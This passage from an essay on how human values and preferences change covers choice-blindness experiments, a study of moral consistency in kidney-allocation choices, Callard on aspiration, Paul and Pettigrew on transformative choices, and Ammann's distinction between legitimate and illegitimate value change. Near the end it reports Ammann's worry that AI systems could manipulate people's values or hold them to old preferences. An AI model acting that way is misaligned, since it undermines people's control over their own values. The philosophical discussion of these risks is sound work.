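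Petitmengin and colleagues showed that people can recall much more about a choice than they usually report. After some choices, an interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the participant relive the decision, asking, for example, what she had looked at first. People then caught 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without the interview. The interviewer had also swapped the photographs, and so knew the right answer. Talking about a face for half an hour may also make it easier to remember. Still, people could hardly have caught so many swaps if the first choice had left no trace.

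Participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised, reacted to the swaps they reported but not to the ones they seemed to miss. This suggests that participants who said nothing had missed the swap, rather than being too polite to mention it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* also found no sign that a tendency to go along with social demands explained the effect.

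In a thesis written at Lund under Johansson and Hall, Vogel counts at least 60 studies that have replicated choice blindness, on topics from chocolate to politics and investments. The count comes from within their group and can't include unpublished failures, but the Singapore and French results came from separate teams. The basic effect is well established, though how long it changes what people like is much less certain.

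The two explanations are compatible, because people may miss a swap through inattention and then come to like what they have just defended. Both apply mainly to weak likings. Nobody has tested this on Nora, but she knows Brahms so well that she would almost certainly notice if someone told her she had chosen Debussy. The ratings psychologists use to measure private taste are more vulnerable, because they are often of unfamiliar faces and paintings. When someone rates the same thing twice, the ratings may agree partly because the first influenced the second.

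### The same patients again

We might expect people to hold steadier views on matters of life and death. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and drinking before the diagnosis. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order each time.

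On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. A rate of 20% means that someone who sees a case ten times picks the same patient eight times. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

Keswani and colleagues also used each person's answers in a session to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two sets of weights matched in their predictions for new cases, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). About half the participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and taking a shortcut. Their choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

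Another 153 people gave unsteady answers, and their estimated weights shifted a lot. This is weak evidence that they changed their moral views. Sixty answers determine eight weights only roughly, so anyone who answers erratically will seem to have new weights each time. The measure of shift also adds up the squared changes between sessions, so it can only grow.

The repeated cases could provide a better test. A person who gives two different answers to the same case in one session has probably not changed her moral outlook, so those differences show how much she wavers. Larger differences between sessions than within them would suggest a real change. The published stability score combines repetitions within and between sessions.

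Models trained on one person's answers made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the 153 unsteady people than for the steadiest 147. Predictions for the unsteady group also got worse over time in three of four tests. GPT-2, an old and small language model, was trained on everybody's answers together and did worse than the personal models for every group. A stronger model might have done better, but here other people's answers did not make up for having less data about the individual.

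### The student of music

People also change their values on purpose. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. She may struggle to stay awake through a symphony, and promise herself chocolate if she listens to the end.

Callard's music student would think she had failed if she got top marks in the class and still heard nothing special in the music. If she only wanted an easy credit, the class would serve a value she already had. She can't yet say what there is to hear, and she would hardly need the class if she could. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they stand in for better reasons, which she will fully understand only once she has changed.

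Suppose researchers had a complete record of the student's present preferences, including how she would choose between any two recordings. They would know that she prefers pop songs to Brahms, and perhaps chocolate to both. A recommender trained on this record would steer her away from the symphonies she spends her Thursday evenings trying to learn to love. The record could be correct in every entry and still leave out that she wants her taste to change.

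The researchers could add that she wants to love classical music. That would help them predict that she will turn up on Thursday, but it wouldn't specify the value she is after. A pill that made her enjoy any sound with violins in it might satisfy the new entry, but she would probably feel cheated.

A sceptic could reply that the student needs no special kind of reason. Friends she trusts love this music, and she wants whatever they get out of it. That desire is as ordinary as ordering a dish because a friend recommended it, and it could go in the record.

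This explains well why she signs up. It is less convincing halfway through the term, when she notices a theme returning in another key and starts listening for that instead of for her friends' sake. By then she has grasped part of the value, but neither the original record nor her friends' advice describes it.

The sceptic is right that such facts would improve a forecast, and so would data on earlier students. If 60 out of 100 still went to concerts five years later, researchers would have a reasonable starting estimate of how likely this student is to do the same, but they still wouldn't know whether she will end up loving Brahms or Debussy.

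### A choice that changes its own judge

The music student can change gradually, and can drop the class if it isn't working. Many larger choices are harder to try out. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that both teach a person what something is like, which they could not have learned beforehand, and change what they care about. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) gives tasting a durian, a fruit with a unique flavour, as an example of the first kind of change. Having a child can bring both kinds.

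Decision theory normally tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't do this if she has no idea what being a parent would be like for her. Even if she knew, she might face a conflict like this one, with invented values:

| | Stay childless | Have a child |
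|---|---|---|
| Her values now | 8 | 3 |
| Her values as a parent | 4 | 9 |

A complete record of her present preferences would contain only the top row. It would correctly show that she prefers to stay childless but omit the values by which she would judge the decision as a parent.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that decision theory can handle choices that may change a person's values. According to him, a woman deciding whether to have a child can treat her future values as uncertain, and use statistics and other parents' accounts to estimate how likely each possibility is. She can then give each of her selves a weight and add up their weighted values. If her present self gets a weight of 0.7 and her parent self 0.3, staying childless scores (0.7 × 8) + (0.3 × 4) = 6.8, and having a child scores 4.8. If the weights are swapped, the scores are 5.2 and 7.2, so she should have the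 child.

This shows that the choice can be made rationally, which is a good reply to Paul. But the answer depends on how much her future self's values count, which is itself a question of value. The statistics are also most useful to a typical person, and a woman with very unusual values might learn little from how satisfied the average parent is.

Randell raises a different objection, to how Pettigrew measures values. Pettigrew uses the gambles people would accept. Suppose a woman's scale puts a trip round the world at 10 and no trip at 0. If she is indifferent between a trip to Italy and a 75% chance of the world trip, with no trip otherwise, then Italy is worth 7.5. Randell argues that this fails when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. A mountaineer who values having faced the danger would not value a guaranteed safe climb in the same way. Randell thinks the same is true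 of many transformative choices, such as becoming a teacher despite the risk of growing cynical. If so, the method may give the wrong values for the choices Pettigrew wants it to handle.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The music student and the people in Lund could both come to like something they had not liked before, but most of us would object only to what happened in Lund. In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change, mainly by how the change comes about. Roughly, a change is illegitimate to the extent that the process undermines a person's ability to determine how her own values develop. Ammann fears that AI systems could cause illegitimate changes, or could prevent legitimate ones by holding people to their old preferences.

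We can't reliably apply the distinction by asking the person afterwards whether she is happy with the change, because people who missed a swap sincerely defended the wrong face, and members of a cult usually approve of having joined. A useful record would therefore have to show how the change happened, including what other people told her and whether it was true, whether she knew that someone was trying to influence her, and whether she could have stopped.

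For the music student, much of this is easy to find out. She chose to enroll, knew what the class was for, and could leave. But a teacher who mocked anyone who looked bored might still have frightened her into admiring Brahms. Her answers at the end of term could be the same either way, so the record would have to include what happened in class.

Childhood influences are harder to judge, because a small child has hardly any settled way of developing her own values for them to undermine. Nora's aunt played the Clarinet Quintet whenever she babysat. Nobody would call this manipulation, but Nora didn't choose it either. Perhaps an upbringing is legitimate if it leaves the child able to question it later. To check that, we would need to know how Nora responded to other music over the following decades, and whether anyone punished her for liking it.

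For a society, we learn even less from average answers before and after a change. Suppose that approval of divorce rises from 40% to 60% in twenty years. People may have heard good arguments and changed their minds, older opponents may have died, or a government may have jailed the editors who disagreed with it. Surveys would show the same 20-point rise in each case, and even re-interviewing the same people would show only how many had changed their minds. Researchers would also need to know what people were free to read, whether opponents could speak safely, and whether a later majority could reverse the change. Some of this is easier to find out for a society than for a person, because laws, newspapers and school syllabuses leave a public record, while personal influences such as an aunt's choice of music usually don't.

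Generational replacement raises a problem that doesn't arise for one person, because it can change a population's values without any individual change to call legitimate or illegitimate. Its legitimacy then depends on how the young acquired their values, so we have to consider childhood again.

It can also be unclear whose self-determination counts. A majority might freely adopt a new value and then require schools to teach it to the children of a minority that rejects it. The majority has determined its own values, but the minority parents have lost some control over what their children learn. The children may gain or lose freedom, depending on whether the school lets them hear both sides.
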